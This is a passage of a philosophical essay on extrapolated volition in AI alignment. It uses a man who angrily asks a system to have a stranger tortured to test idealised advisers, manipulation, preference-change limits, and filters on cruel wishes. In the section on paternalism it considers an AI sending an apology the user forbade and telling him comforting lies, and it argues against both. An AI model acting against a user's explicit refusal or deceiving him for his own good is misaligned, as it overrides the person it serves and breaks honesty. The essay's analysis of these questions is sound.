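Full information would also require a mind vastly larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with tiny, flowing mirrors that compute something he has no concept for. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has become an alien whose tastes are irrelevant to him. Few people would decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a godlike mind, and anyone who uses that test for humans needs to explain why humans are different.

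More facts also wouldn't necessarily settle a conflict between values. If the insulted man can't work out how to weigh mercy against pride from what he knows now, he might not be able to even if he knew everything else. Designers therefore add other conditions, such as empathy, vivid imagination and calm. Carlsmith asks why calm judgments should count for more than heated ones.

In a 2005 passage that Gwern quotes in *Against utilitarianism*, the philosopher David Enoch points out that checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could never make the watch wrong. Similarly, calm is useful when the man is trying to judge something that doesn't depend on his mood, such as what the stranger meant or how he himself will feel next week. But suppose he has all of that right, and the only remaining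 question is how much revenge is worth to him. If reflection determines the answer instead of discovering it, getting the answer right can't be his reason for being calm.

There are still reasons to prefer the cool hour. The man will spend most of his life calm and will have to live with the consequences then. He may also prefer to make decisions when calm. The first reason gives weight to his interests over time, which is sensible but already a judgment about what matters. The second relies on his own attitudes.

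### Asking him how to extrapolate him

Yudkowsky relies on those attitudes when he asks what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were", with their volition extrapolated as they wish. This is attractive because nobody else chooses the ideal. But the man may have no single ideal. He may admire people who forgive on some days and people who stand up for themselves on others. If he needs an idealisation procedure to resolve that conflict, he has to choose the procedure first. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the disagreement by voting under the best system. The man's choice might also depend on the weather, his breakfast or the last book he read.

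Following his present wishes about procedure also gives them authority over everything else he wants, which raises the problem of Harriet's second-order desire again. It makes those wishes impossible to criticise, too. If the man approved of a strict method for making his principles consistent, then learned that it would leave him indifferent to his brother, he could reasonably conclude that the method is faulty. Some people would also choose very poor methods. A man raised in a feuding family might want the system to base its answer only on what his grandfather would have done.

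The appeal to idealised attitudes, on which he wouldn't choose that method if he had reflected properly, is circular in its simplest form. It defines the right way to idealise him as the way he would choose if someone had already idealised him in the right way.

One way to avoid the circularity is to look for a procedure that anyone who goes through it ends up endorsing. Carlsmith thinks this test is much too easy to pass. Suppose a system keeps the insulted man furious for a year, until revenge is the only thing he cares about. He will probably be grateful for that year. If he had spent it learning to forgive, he would probably be grateful for that instead. The test rules out procedures that people regret, but we can't use it to choose between two that people end up endorsing.

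Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. A designer could define the man's volition as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step. Carlsmith sees no reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years, since the checkers could make mistakes too. The designer needs such a reason if the procedure is supposed to define the right answer, whereas someone who only wants better advice than he has now can stop once the advice is useful.

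### Ideal advisers

Philosophers met many of these problems long before anyone proposed extrapolation for AI. A LessWrong essay, updated in 2013 and co-written by a user called crazy88, traces the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. On a simple version, something is good for a person if he would want it when fully informed. This fails for someone planning a trip to the cinema, who has good reason to look up the times, because a fully informed version of him already knows them and has no wish to look. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) avoids the problem by defining a person's good as what the informed version would want the actual, uninformed person to want, which in effect makes the informed version an ideal adviser.

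David Sobel raised four objections to such theories in 1994, which crazy88 and a co-author apply to extrapolated volition. The first is that a person has too many possible advisers, because his outlook changes with age. His fully informed self at 20 may disagree with his fully informed self at 60. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to compare the strength of their preferences.

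The next two objections concern how the adviser learns what different lives are like. Sobel thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. The adviser might therefore have to live a life, forget it, live the next, and finally recover all the memories. But remembering a quiet life among thousands of others may be very unlike living it, so the adviser might still misjudge it. The process might also drive him insane. Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might think the actual person would be better off dead because his life is so limited, much as someone might judge his own life after severe brain damage.

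Connie Rosati added two more objections in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, she argues that what is good for someone has to connect with what that person cares about. A woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy her adviser needs to understand how this hurts them, so she may not care what the adviser wants for her. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would want it. Rosati also doubts that an ideal adviser is possible. Anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity would be so changeable that no stable personality would be left to prefer either.

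The insulted man's adviser would presumably need to know what it is like to forgive, to take revenge and perhaps to be tortured. The adviser would very probably advise against torture. But an insensitive man could ask why the opinion of someone so different should count as his own.

These objections most damage theories that demand perfect advice. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, and that she might accept one who knows as much as the person could know. He also thinks she shows only that ideal advisers are puzzling to imagine, not that they are impossible. Gwern rejects the assumption that an adviser must never make a mistake, because no moral system could meet that standard.

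crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament. The AI simulates versions of the person from different ages and along different paths, then lets them vote and trade. None of them needs amnesia, and the parliament has a way to settle disagreements. But its members might still think the actual person better off dead, and if most possible lives drive people insane, choosing members at random would produce a parliament of the insane. The voting rules also need choosing, which brings back Carlsmith's problem.

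Their defence is that the parliament only has to help an AI estimate what is good for someone, not define it. This is a fair answer to complaints about small errors, but it is less convincing when two equally reasonable parliaments reach opposite conclusions, because an estimate can be accurate only if there is a fact about what is good for that person.

### Two conversations in either order

Versions of the same person can disagree just because things happened to them in a different order. Suppose the insulted man has calmed down and has no settled view about the stranger. His attitude can range from −10, where he strongly wants the stranger to suffer, to +10, where he strongly wants to forgive him, and it starts at 0. He has two conversations, one with the stranger, who explains himself, and one with an old friend who thinks insults demand an answer. Each conversation moves him 4 points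 toward the other person's side if he is neutral or already leans that way, but only 1 point if he leans the other way, because he then mostly listens for weaknesses in the argument.

| Order | Start | After the first conversation | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, then friend | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| Friend, then stranger | 0 | −4 | −3 |

Both versions of the man have heard the same words, and neither needs to believe anything false, but one wants to forgive and the other wants the stranger to suffer. Repeating both conversations in the same order moves the two versions further apart, to +6 and −6. The order matters because the first conversation changes how he interprets the second. If each conversation always moved him 4 points, he would finish at 0 either way.

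The process is familiar, even though the numbers are invented. Carlsmith describes someone who meets Suzy, a fan of the Stoics and cryptocurrency, then moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and spends time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else first, he might have found Seneca dull.

Asking the two versions of the man which order was better wouldn't help. One will be glad he met the stranger before his friend could prejudice him. The other will be glad his friend had warned him about people who are good at excuses. A system that only simulated these conversations could run both orders and discover that his volition has a wide spread. A system that arranged real conversations could try only one order, since he can have the first conversation only once.

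### Persuasion and insight

A system that arranges the conversations could determine whether the man ends up forgiving the stranger without lying to him, and it is hard to say whether that would be manipulation. One warning sign that Carlsmith considers is persuasion that would work whatever its content, like that of an orator who could convince people of anything. But people also become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few of them regard that attachment as brainwashing. Influence that does depend on its content can also be hard to judge. Carlsmith imagines a novel with no false statements or logical errors that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may consider the novel brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he will think it opened his eyes.

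In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes doubts that a principled line separates counsel from manipulation. He thinks the ordinary concept depends on the Active Self, the imaginary inner agent that seems to be the source of a person's choices. People feel manipulated when their actions seem to come from someone else's will instead of their own. They also tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. Since every desire has causes outside the person, Byrnes doesn't expect a scientifically accurate account of the mind to preserve the distinction.

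He reviews several attempts to define manipulation without relying on these intuitions:

- **Compare with inaction.** An AI could avoid making a person want anything different from what he would want if it did nothing. But telling the insulted man that the stranger was delirious would also change what he wants.
- **Compare with ideal reflection.** An AI could move people only towards what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to do it, and he cites Carlsmith's doubts about whether such reflection has a definite result.
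- **Indifference.** An AI could provide information without caring what people end up wanting. Byrnes finds this close to the ordinary idea. His worry is that an AI can't explain something difficult unless it cares whether the listener understands, and understanding changes desires.
- **Human judgment.** An AI could learn which kinds of influence people approve of. But it might gradually change what they approve of.

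The insulted man's case shows the trouble with indifference. A system that explained torture well enough for him to grasp what it does could predict that he would probably want it less, yet it would be odd to call the explanation manipulative. Designers could ask the system to aim only at his understanding and let his wishes follow, but a system that could predict the effect on his wishes might take it into account when choosing what to explain.

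Byrnes is mostly concerned with future AI that works like a brain and has its own goals, and he declines to comment on language models. People get by with a vague idea of manipulation, which is good enough for condemning someone who keeps a man awake all night or hides an apology from him. The vagueness is more dangerous when a powerful system is pursuing a particular outcome, because the system may find forms of influence that the idea doesn't clearly rule out.

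In 2024, Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of changing preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes the model as treating a person's preferences as part of the world that an AI's actions can change. The model shows that standard methods favour preferences held at different times. Learning from demonstrations favours a person's initial preferences, training on human feedback favours later ones, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages the person immediately.

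Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule: the AI chooses only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always satisfies this rule, but few other policies may do so in practice. Calling a taxi to take the insulted man home might qualify. Persuading him to sleep on his request probably wouldn't, because it is worse than leaving him alone by the preferences he has while angry.

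### Could a manipulated person meet the condition?

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence what people want, and propose limits on how it does so. One of these is a condition for reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of events up to time T, including what the system did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed. θ_T stands for his preferences at T, and D measures how dissatisfied he is with τ, judged by θ_T. D is high if he thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. The system must keep D below a tolerance, ε.

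A manipulated person can satisfy this condition, because they judge the manipulation by the preferences it produced. If a system had the stranger tortured and spent the night persuading the man to approve, both D and his reported regret would be low the next morning. Byrnes observes that a brainwashed person would be happy in hindsight about the brainwashing, and concludes that the judgment should ideally be made beforehand.

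The choice of T matters even without persuasion. Ten minutes after the torture, the man may still be furious and perfectly satisfied. Kanwal and Tran use a single fixed time for simplicity but mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer period.

Their other conditions cover part of the gap. The system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It must also limit how far and how quickly his preferences diverge from those he would have developed under a baseline policy. A night of lies would break the first rule, and very effective persuasion over the same night would probably break the second. They also want the system to limit conflict between a person's immediate wants and his deeper values, and to keep his options open when it is unsure what he wants.

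The two conversations are a harder test because they need not involve any false beliefs, so the rule about errors doesn't apply. The man ends up 6 points apart depending on which conversation comes first, and a designer could forbid the system to move him more than 5 points from the baseline. But someone would have to specify the baseline order. If he would have run into his friend first by chance, the limit would prevent the system from introducing him to the stranger first, though it is hard to see why the accidental order deserves protection.

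A limit on influence also restricts good influence. Talking a furious man out of torture changes his preferences a great deal in a short time. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that doing nothing is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences lead towards violence or addiction, and suggest that a human tutor might be the baseline in education. They leave the baseline, the measures and the tolerances open because these involve value judgments. The framework is an untested sketch. Its main benefit is that it makes designers state those judgments openly.

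### A theorem in favour of reflection

Reflecting before acting on a wish can still help. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that under certain conditions a person can expect to do better by refining their values before acting. Refining means dividing an option into more specific versions and working out what each is worth. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. They seem to be in conflict until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

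Suppose the insulted man values "getting even" at 4. He hasn't distinguished hurting the stranger from getting a public apology, and if he acted now he would be equally likely to end up with either. On reflection, he finds that hurting the stranger is worth 1 to him and the apology is worth 7:

Without refining: (½ × 1) + (½ × 7) = 4

After refining: the larger of 1 and 7 = 7

The larger of two numbers is never below their average, and is above it whenever they differ. So the man expects to gain from refining as long as he thinks the two versions might differ in value. Even if both are worth less than he hoped, choosing the better one is better than leaving it to chance. London and Mohseni conclude that refining first strictly dominates acting without refining.

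The main theorem assumes that reflection has no downside. A second result deducts a fixed amount of value for each refinement and assumes that the gains shrink steadily towards zero. The person should then continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the deduction. If three refinements would be worth 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the deduction is 1 each time, he should do two, for a net gain of 2.5. Someone who sees a child step off the kerb should do none, because the harm from delay far outweighs what any insight is likely to be worth.

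The theorem also assumes that the value a person puts on an option now equals the average value he expects to put on it after reflection, and this assumption matters more for the angry request. The man doesn't meet it if he knows his own temper, because he then expects to value the torture much less in the morning. London and Mohseni also set aside experiences that transform what people want. They model someone who becomes more precise about commitments he already has, whereas the talks with the stranger and the friend seem to give the man new ones. The theorem is a good argument for asking an angry man exactly what he wants before anyone acts, but a designer can't use it to decide which changes of heart to trust.

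### Acting without a single answer

Perhaps enough reflection would make the differences disappear. The man's two conversations made his possible selves differ, but after a thousand more they might agree. Nobody knows how often this would happen. Some people think it is rational to act as if different reflection procedures would converge anyway, because if they never agree, a person loses nothing by following one of them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this is true only for people who are unsure of their values. Someone with firm convictions could lose them by following a procedure whose result was more or less arbitrary.

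Volitions may also be acceptable even if they are vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are clearly bald. A reader responding to Gwern defends ideal advisers in this way. If some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for him. There may likewise be no answer yet to whether the insulted man should forgive the stranger.

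A system could then act on someone's volition only when almost every reasonable procedure for reflection gives the same result. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to eat bricks or torture cats, however much they disagreed about everything else. In the example of the angry request, a night's sleep, a talk with almost any friend and a fuller picture of the stranger would each lead the man to reject torture, so the system wouldn't need to know which was the correct form of reflection. But whether he would forgive the stranger depends on the order of two conversations, so the system should leave that decision to him.

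Someone still has to decide which reflection procedures are reasonable, and excluding a year of brooding among vengeful friends already favours one kind of answer. But this decision requires much less precision than choosing a single procedure, because a few bad choices among many would rarely change a nearly unanimous result. The drawback is that requiring near-unanimity would often leave the system with nothing to act on, especially when someone wants help choosing between two good lives.

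Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the search for a hidden goal that humanity shares. They object that coherent extrapolated volition treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that people's better selves would reject. In their view, people can disagree fundamentally and still live together, because norms, courts and legislatures keep their conflicts under control. They would rather study how these arrangements work than look for an objective that everyone would eventually endorse.

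This is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who wants the AI to act only where extrapolated volitions agree, and who allows for disagreements that never go away. But if people's volitions agree on very little, people will still rely mostly on norms and institutions to live together, as Leibo and colleagues would expect.

They write mainly about societies, though a single person may also have conflicting desires with no hidden goal behind them. He might manage the conflict with rules, such as never answering an insult on the same day, or asking his sister first. A system could help him keep those rules without trying to discover what he wants deep down. This approach resembles Bratman's account of self-governing policies and has the same weakness, since a man who has always avenged insults is also following a rule.

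Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best treated as advisers whom a person may ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, because what he would want under certain conditions is only a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. A system could do the same for the insulted man by telling him what several versions of himself would want and letting him choose. It would still have to decide when to ask him and which version to describe first.

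## Cruel wishes that survive reflection, and the right to overrule

A man whose possible selves disagree can choose which of them to listen to, but when the insulted man's wish is settled, all his possible selves want the same thing. However he reflects, and whether he hears the stranger or his friend first, he calmly wants the stranger tortured and doesn't want to become someone who wouldn't. In Yudkowsky's terms, there is almost no spread or muddle. The distance is zero because extrapolation leads back to what he already asked for, so an accurate report of his volition would be that he wants the torture.

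In the two easier versions, the man's own attitudes gave a reason to refuse, because he had disowned the passing impulse and would regret the angry request. Neither reason applies here. We can't dismiss this case as impossible just by saying that a man who still wants torture hasn't reflected properly. If his conclusion is the only sign that his reflection failed, then "reflecting properly" just means reflecting until one gives up cruelty. That definition protects the stranger only because whoever wrote it had already decided that cruelty is wrong. A system that used it would be acting on that person's morality and calling it the man's volition.

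### The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an extreme version of this man, an "ideally coherent Caligula". Unlike the real Roman emperor, this Caligula makes no mistakes of fact or reasoning, and all his attitudes fit together. He wants above all to make other people suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether he has any reason not to.

Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard deny that Gibbard's Caligula, whose cruel wish survives reflection, is possible. They argue that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own capacity to choose goals, and can't consistently value it in themselves while treating it as worthless in others. If they are right, Caligula's wish contains a contradiction that enough thought would expose, and extrapolation would remove the wish without relying on anyone's moral opinions. The usual reply is that Caligula can value his own capacity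 because it is his, just as people love their own children without loving everyone's. Gibbard offered Caligula as evidence that consistency alone doesn't lead to morality, and the Kantians have not persuaded most of their opponents otherwise.

Sharon Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula is possible and that he would have reason to torture people. According to *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, she holds that a person's reasons depend on their normative point of view, roughly everything they value and how it fits together. Street thinks her conclusion is easier to accept once we picture Caligula properly. Real tyrants are frightened and inconsistent, and would probably have reasons to stop if they thought harder, whereas a perfectly coherent Caligula would be more like an alien. His reasons are also not ours, so we can condemn him and have every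 reason to stop him.

Moral realists think Street gives up too much, because the victim's pain is a reason for Caligula to stop even if he doesn't care about it and fails to see that it is a reason. Street replies that Caligula could be just as confident that everyone else is failing to see the real reasons. If the moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, then people who value kindness are like someone with one ticket in an enormous lottery, who has no reason to think it has won. A realist can answer that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, and nobody has shown that every possible morality is equally likely to be true. This is a fair answer, but it lets people use their own moral convictions to judge which moralities are likely to be true, and Caligula could do the same.

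Gibbard's view lies somewhere between these. He thinks that someone who says Caligula has no reason to torture is expressing a view about what to do in Caligula's position, not reporting a fact about Caligula's mind. One can therefore accept that Caligula is perfectly coherent and still deny that he has any reason to torture.

The dispute matters less to the stranger than it might seem. Everyone here except the Kantians agrees about what Caligula wants. Even on Street's view, which concedes the most to him, his reasons give nobody else a reason to help. A designer could refuse to build a torture machine without settling the nature of moral truth. The worrying design is one that defines the right action as whatever the user's extrapolated volition recommends, because such a system would adopt Caligula's values as soon as he switched it on.

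### Leaving malice out of the count

The economist John Harsanyi faced the problem as a utilitarian who measured the good of society by how far people get what they prefer. He counted only a person's *true* preferences, which are those they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He distinguished these from *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on error, carelessness or strong emotion. This idealisation procedure is much like Yudkowsky's, and it would remove the angry request.

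Harsanyi saw that some true preferences are still cruel, so he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation altogether. Suppose that torturing a stranger would reduce his welfare by 200 units and give 300 people 1 unit of malicious pleasure each. An ordinary utilitarian sum gives 300 − 200 = +100 in favour of the torture. If the malicious pleasures count for nothing, the total is −200 however many sadists there are.

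Harsanyi defended the exclusion by arguing that our reason for satisfying other people's preferences is goodwill and human sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one man can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The man remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't count there. Harsanyi doesn't claim that the sadist secretly wants something kinder. He also held that a person's own preferences are the only standard for what is good for that person, so he could grant that the torture would be good for the insulted man and still give it no weight.

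This openly brings in a moral standard, so anyone who doesn't accept that morality rests on sympathy can see where to object. The list of excluded motives is harder to defend. It includes resentment, and excluding everything the insulted man wants out of resentment would also discard his claim to an apology. The list may also miss the settled wish. If he wants the torture because he calmly believes that the stranger deserves it, he need not be sadistic or malicious, and Harsanyi would have to say that the belief itself is wrong. Harsanyi knew that the boundary was unclear, and noted that an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, had proposed counting only people's "legitimate" interests without giving a formal test for them. He thought that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward.

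In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) tries to exclude cruel preferences using as little outside morality as possible. A legal right protects the stranger at the end of the process, by blocking the result if society adds up what everyone wants and the total favours torturing him. Goodin wants a filter at the beginning, so that the desire to torture never enters the sum, because people show disrespect through their attitudes as well as their actions. Even if a system carefully weighed the man's enjoyment against the stranger's agony and decided in the stranger's favour, the weighing itself would insult the stranger.

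Goodin gives five grounds for such a filter:

- **Misleading choices.** People's choices may not reflect what they prefer, for example when they lack information.
- **Mutual restraint.** Each person would give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else did the same.
- **Stated second-order preferences.** People may wish they didn't have a preference.
- **Implied second-order preferences.** A preference may conflict with something more central that the person wants without admitting it.
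- **The purpose of counting.** Respect and sympathy are the reasons for counting preferences at all, and they can't require us to count cruel ones.

The first and third deal with ordinary impulses but not with the settled wish, because the man who has it is informed and glad to have it. Under the fourth, Goodin argues that kicking a person satisfies a sadist more than kicking a dog only because other people recognise the person's greater dignity. If public policy degraded people as the sadist demands, his cruelty would lose its point. He therefore has a hidden interest in a society that respects human dignity, and a government that ignores his demands serves that interest.

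This argument may work against a sadist who wants cruelty to become public policy, but it doesn't work well against the insulted man, who wants one stranger tortured once. Society would still recognise human dignity, so he would lose nothing that made the torture satisfying. And if he only wants the stranger to feel pain, he may never have cared about dignity.

Mutual restraint is more promising. Most people would gladly give up the power to have strangers tortured in return for safety from others who might use it. But the bargain appeals to people who are roughly equal in power. A man who owned the only machine of this kind would have nothing to fear and so no reason to agree. We could say that he would agree if he didn't know who owned the machine, but that requires him to be impartial, which is a moral demand. The fifth ground is Harsanyi's argument again, and it does protect the stranger.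 Goodin concedes that we may eventually want to exclude more than a person's own preferences can justify, and will then have to rely on ideals that don't come from those preferences.

### Other people's objections and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky doesn't want programmers to decide which motives count. His main protection against cruel wishes is that the AI consults everyone, including strangers. When critics worry that other people are no good, he asks what standard they are judging by. Their revulsion at an imagined cruel result is also part of a human mind, so extrapolation would include it.

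This gives no one's ethics a special place, but it can fail if enough people don't recoil. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people care about niceness once the AI has extrapolated them. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might adopt a rule that anyone with computing power may use it as they like, including to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. The majority would lose nothing by it. He calls this "a real possibility". Voting also doesn't directly protect these victims, because they don't exist when the votes are counted. If the insulted man asked for a new mind just like the stranger's to torture in private, the stranger would be safe, but the new mind's protection would depend entirely on other people's sympathy.

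Yudkowsky rejects the obvious solution of writing some rights into the system. He argues that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that a programmer who makes their own list binding on everyone is taking over the world. He also expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that humanity's volition would adopt a bill of rights itself soon after the system started.

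He reserves the right to refuse to help people get certain things, even if they wanted them with fully coherent volitions, and he thinks the AI could properly refuse as well. A programmer who objects on moral grounds can decline to work on the project, but this doesn't give the finished AI a conscience, so it isn't clear how the AI would refuse if the cruelty came from the volitions it was built to follow.

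For that reason, Yudkowsky suggests that the design might include a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and can approve or veto it, but not edit it. After a veto, the programmers may try another starting procedure, perhaps one based on an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism. He would allow about three tries, which would limit the programmers' influence over the future to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, the information conveyed by choosing one of three options.

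The judge applies a moral standard, and the design limits both the damage a bad standard could do and the good a sound one could do, since rejecting three cruel outcomes doesn't produce a kind one. The judge may also be shocked by the wrong things. Yudkowsky imagines an American from 1800 looking at the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to this. There would be no point in having a judge who ignored shock, but one who rejected every shocking future would stop moral progress.

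### A floor that no volition can override

*Position*, a 2026 paper, proposes fixed requirements for AI that override people's wishes, including idealised ones. The AI's goal is competence, which means solving the user's problem. It must also be accurate, honest and lawful, and no gain in competence justifies an exception. When no answer meets all three constraints, the AI declines to help. Within these constraints, it can adapt to different people and cultures.

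The paper anticipates the objection that these requirements are only one culture's morality. It replies that each can be checked against something other than anyone's preferences: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against the system's own internal estimates, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably. The requirements are also useful for almost any goal.

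That last claim is a problem for the stranger, because "almost any goal" includes the goal of torturing someone. A coherent Caligula would value accurate information, competent assistants and predictable courts. Lawfulness is the only one of the four requirements that could block the insulted man's wish, and *Position* defines it by how uniformly a state applies its rules, not by what the rules permit. If a country's laws predictably allowed the torture of people who insult others, the floor alone would not forbid it. The paper mentions in passing that safety limits on lawful but harmful requests would remain, but it doesn't derive those limits from the four requirements.

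The paper's examples suggest that it relies on a further standard. It objects to AI that endorses hitting children in places where most people approve of it, but also reports that corporal punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Accuracy would stop an AI from telling parents that hitting is good for a child, but not from helping a parent who knows about the harm and wants to hit the child anyway. To refuse that parent, the AI needs a rule against hurting children, which is the kind of moral rule the floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

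The table applies these safeguards to four versions of the settled wish, assuming that Harsanyi's rule and the floor work as described and that no other safeguards are in place.

| Version of the wish | Exclude malicious motives | Count everyone's volition | Last Judge | Accuracy, honesty, lawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, and most people object | Blocked | Blocked | Hardly needed | Blocked where torture is illegal |
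| Malice, and most people don't mind | Blocked | Possibly allowed | Blocked if the judge objects | Blocked where torture is illegal |
| A calm belief that the stranger deserves it, and most people object | Unclear | Blocked | Hardly needed | Blocked where torture is illegal |
| Malice towards a newly created mind | Blocked | Depends on others' sympathy | Blocked if the judge objects | Depends on whether the law protects such minds |

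Each of these fully protects the stranger only if someone makes a judgment about cruelty, who counts, or what the law should be. That is a reason to make the judgment openly. A rule that a system must not torture people would cover all four rows without a theory of what the insulted man really wants.

### Overruling people in the name of their better selves

A system willing to refuse the cruel man could make the opposite mistake and start overruling everyone. It might decide that a man's better self wants him to forgive the stranger, and send an apology he has forbidden it to send.

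Yudkowsky warned against this with his rule that friends should stop extrapolating where Fred would no longer readily agree. He also wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. He thought genies needed different precautions, and his criticisms of human helpers wouldn't apply to a system that predicted people well and had no taste for interfering. But whoever trains it may enjoy interfering, and the person it overrules can't easily check its predictions.

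Goodin makes a respectable case for some interference. He argues that people are predictably poor judges of their own interests when they are saving face after a failure of will, when they think an unlikely accident will never happen to them, and when the consequences are far away. Public officials don't face the same temptations, so they may judge better. He has in mind policies such as discouraging smoking, where people's repeated attempts to quit are better evidence of what they want than their next cigarette. An AI, similarly, wouldn't share the insulted man's anger. But Goodin relies on elections to keep officials from pushing people too far from what they would accept, and users can't vote out a model.

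Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that Harsanyi's theory threatens freedom even before the question of sadistic preferences arises. If a theory sets aside decisions made rashly or in great excitement, someone has to say which decisions those are. Falling in love, joining a protest and walking out of a bad job often involve strong excitement. Harsanyi could reply that a person's true preferences, as he defines them, might well include all three, but that reply depends on an official or machine identifying those preferences correctly.

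Isaiah Berlin made the best-known version of this objection in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He described how thinkers divide a person into a "real" or higher self and a lower self full of passing desires, and then identify the real self with something larger, such as a nation or a party. Whoever speaks for the real self can then ignore what the actual person says. Berlin accepted that it is sometimes right to coerce people for their own good. He objected to the further claim that they aren't being coerced at all because they have really chosen it, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". By the same distinction, a system can refuse the angry request and say that it won't hurt the stranger. But if it tells the shouting man that he doesn't want the stranger hurt, it is denying something he knows about himself at that moment, even if it is right that he won't want it in the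 morning.

Sugden doubts that people have an inner rational agent, which leads to a stronger objection. If a man has no consistent inner self, a system that overrules him in the name of his real preferences may be imposing preferences that its designers assembled. But leaving people free to get whatever they turn out to want doesn't settle the insulted man's case, because the stranger hasn't accepted any arrangement that lets the insulted man have him tortured.

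Both objections are hard to apply to people who can't yet speak for themselves. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby may have no wish to grow into an adult human, so an AI that followed only the baby's extrapolated volition might turn it into an extremely capable infant. He thinks it would be a mistake to let that happen out of respect for individual choice, though he leaves the question to humanity's volition. Parents overrule babies constantly, and nobody thinks they are impersonating the baby's real self. They are looking after someone who has no settled wishes to override, so the example gives little support to overruling an adult who has them.

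### Refusing, preventing and acting in someone's name

Some of the fear of paternalism comes from treating every departure from a person's instructions as the same thing. After the insulted man asks for torture, a system could:

- decline, tell him so, and do nothing else;
- warn the stranger or call the police if the man sets out to do it himself;
- lie to him, for instance by saying that the stranger has already suffered;
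- send the stranger an apology in his name after he has said not to.

Declining needs the least justification. It leaves the man about where he would be without the system, and the reason for it is to protect the stranger. That reason applies equally to an angry request and a settled wish, so nobody has to predict how the man will feel later. Warning the stranger interferes with the man's plans and perhaps his liberty, so it would need good evidence of danger, but the reason for it is still to protect someone else.

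The lie is tempting because it might leave everyone better off. The man would sleep well and the stranger would be unharmed. *Position* calls this the paternalism loophole. A system trained on good outcomes would learn that false beliefs sometimes help people, as when exaggerated confidence in a treatment makes patients stick to it. The paper treats this kind of deception, done for people's own good, as the mirror image of sycophancy, which deceives people to please them. Its floor forbids both, even if idealised humanity would approve of kind lies. Whatever its weaknesses against cruelty, the floor is much better here than a system that would deceive people whenever it predicted they would thank it later.

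Only the apology depends on a claim about what the man really wants. It is in his name, so the system needs his permission, which he has explicitly refused. A prediction that he will be grateful next year doesn't replace that permission. Yudkowsky's rule that a distant volition should have more power to stop an action than to start one also weighs against apologizing for him.

Declining isn't always mild, however. If a man can't walk and relies on a system to bring his meals, the system in effect controls him when it refuses him dessert for the sake of his health. The same refusal from one shop among twenty would hardly matter. The more a person depends on a system, the closer its refusals come to commands, and the weaker the case for refusing requests that affect only that person. Refusing to torture the stranger is easy to justify however much the person depends on the system.

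People can also give a system authority in advance. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Some users may prefer a system that just follows instructions, and the paper says they should be able to choose one. If the insulted man has told his system while calm not to send messages he writes in a rage, holding back his message that evening is consented guidance. He may still try to revoke the instruction while angry. Letting him revoke it immediately would make it useless, but never letting him revoke it would bind him for life to a single decision. A one-day delay, agreed beforehand, would avoid both problems. But this kind of consent covers only his own affairs, so choosing a perfectly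 obedient system for himself gives him no right to use it against the stranger.

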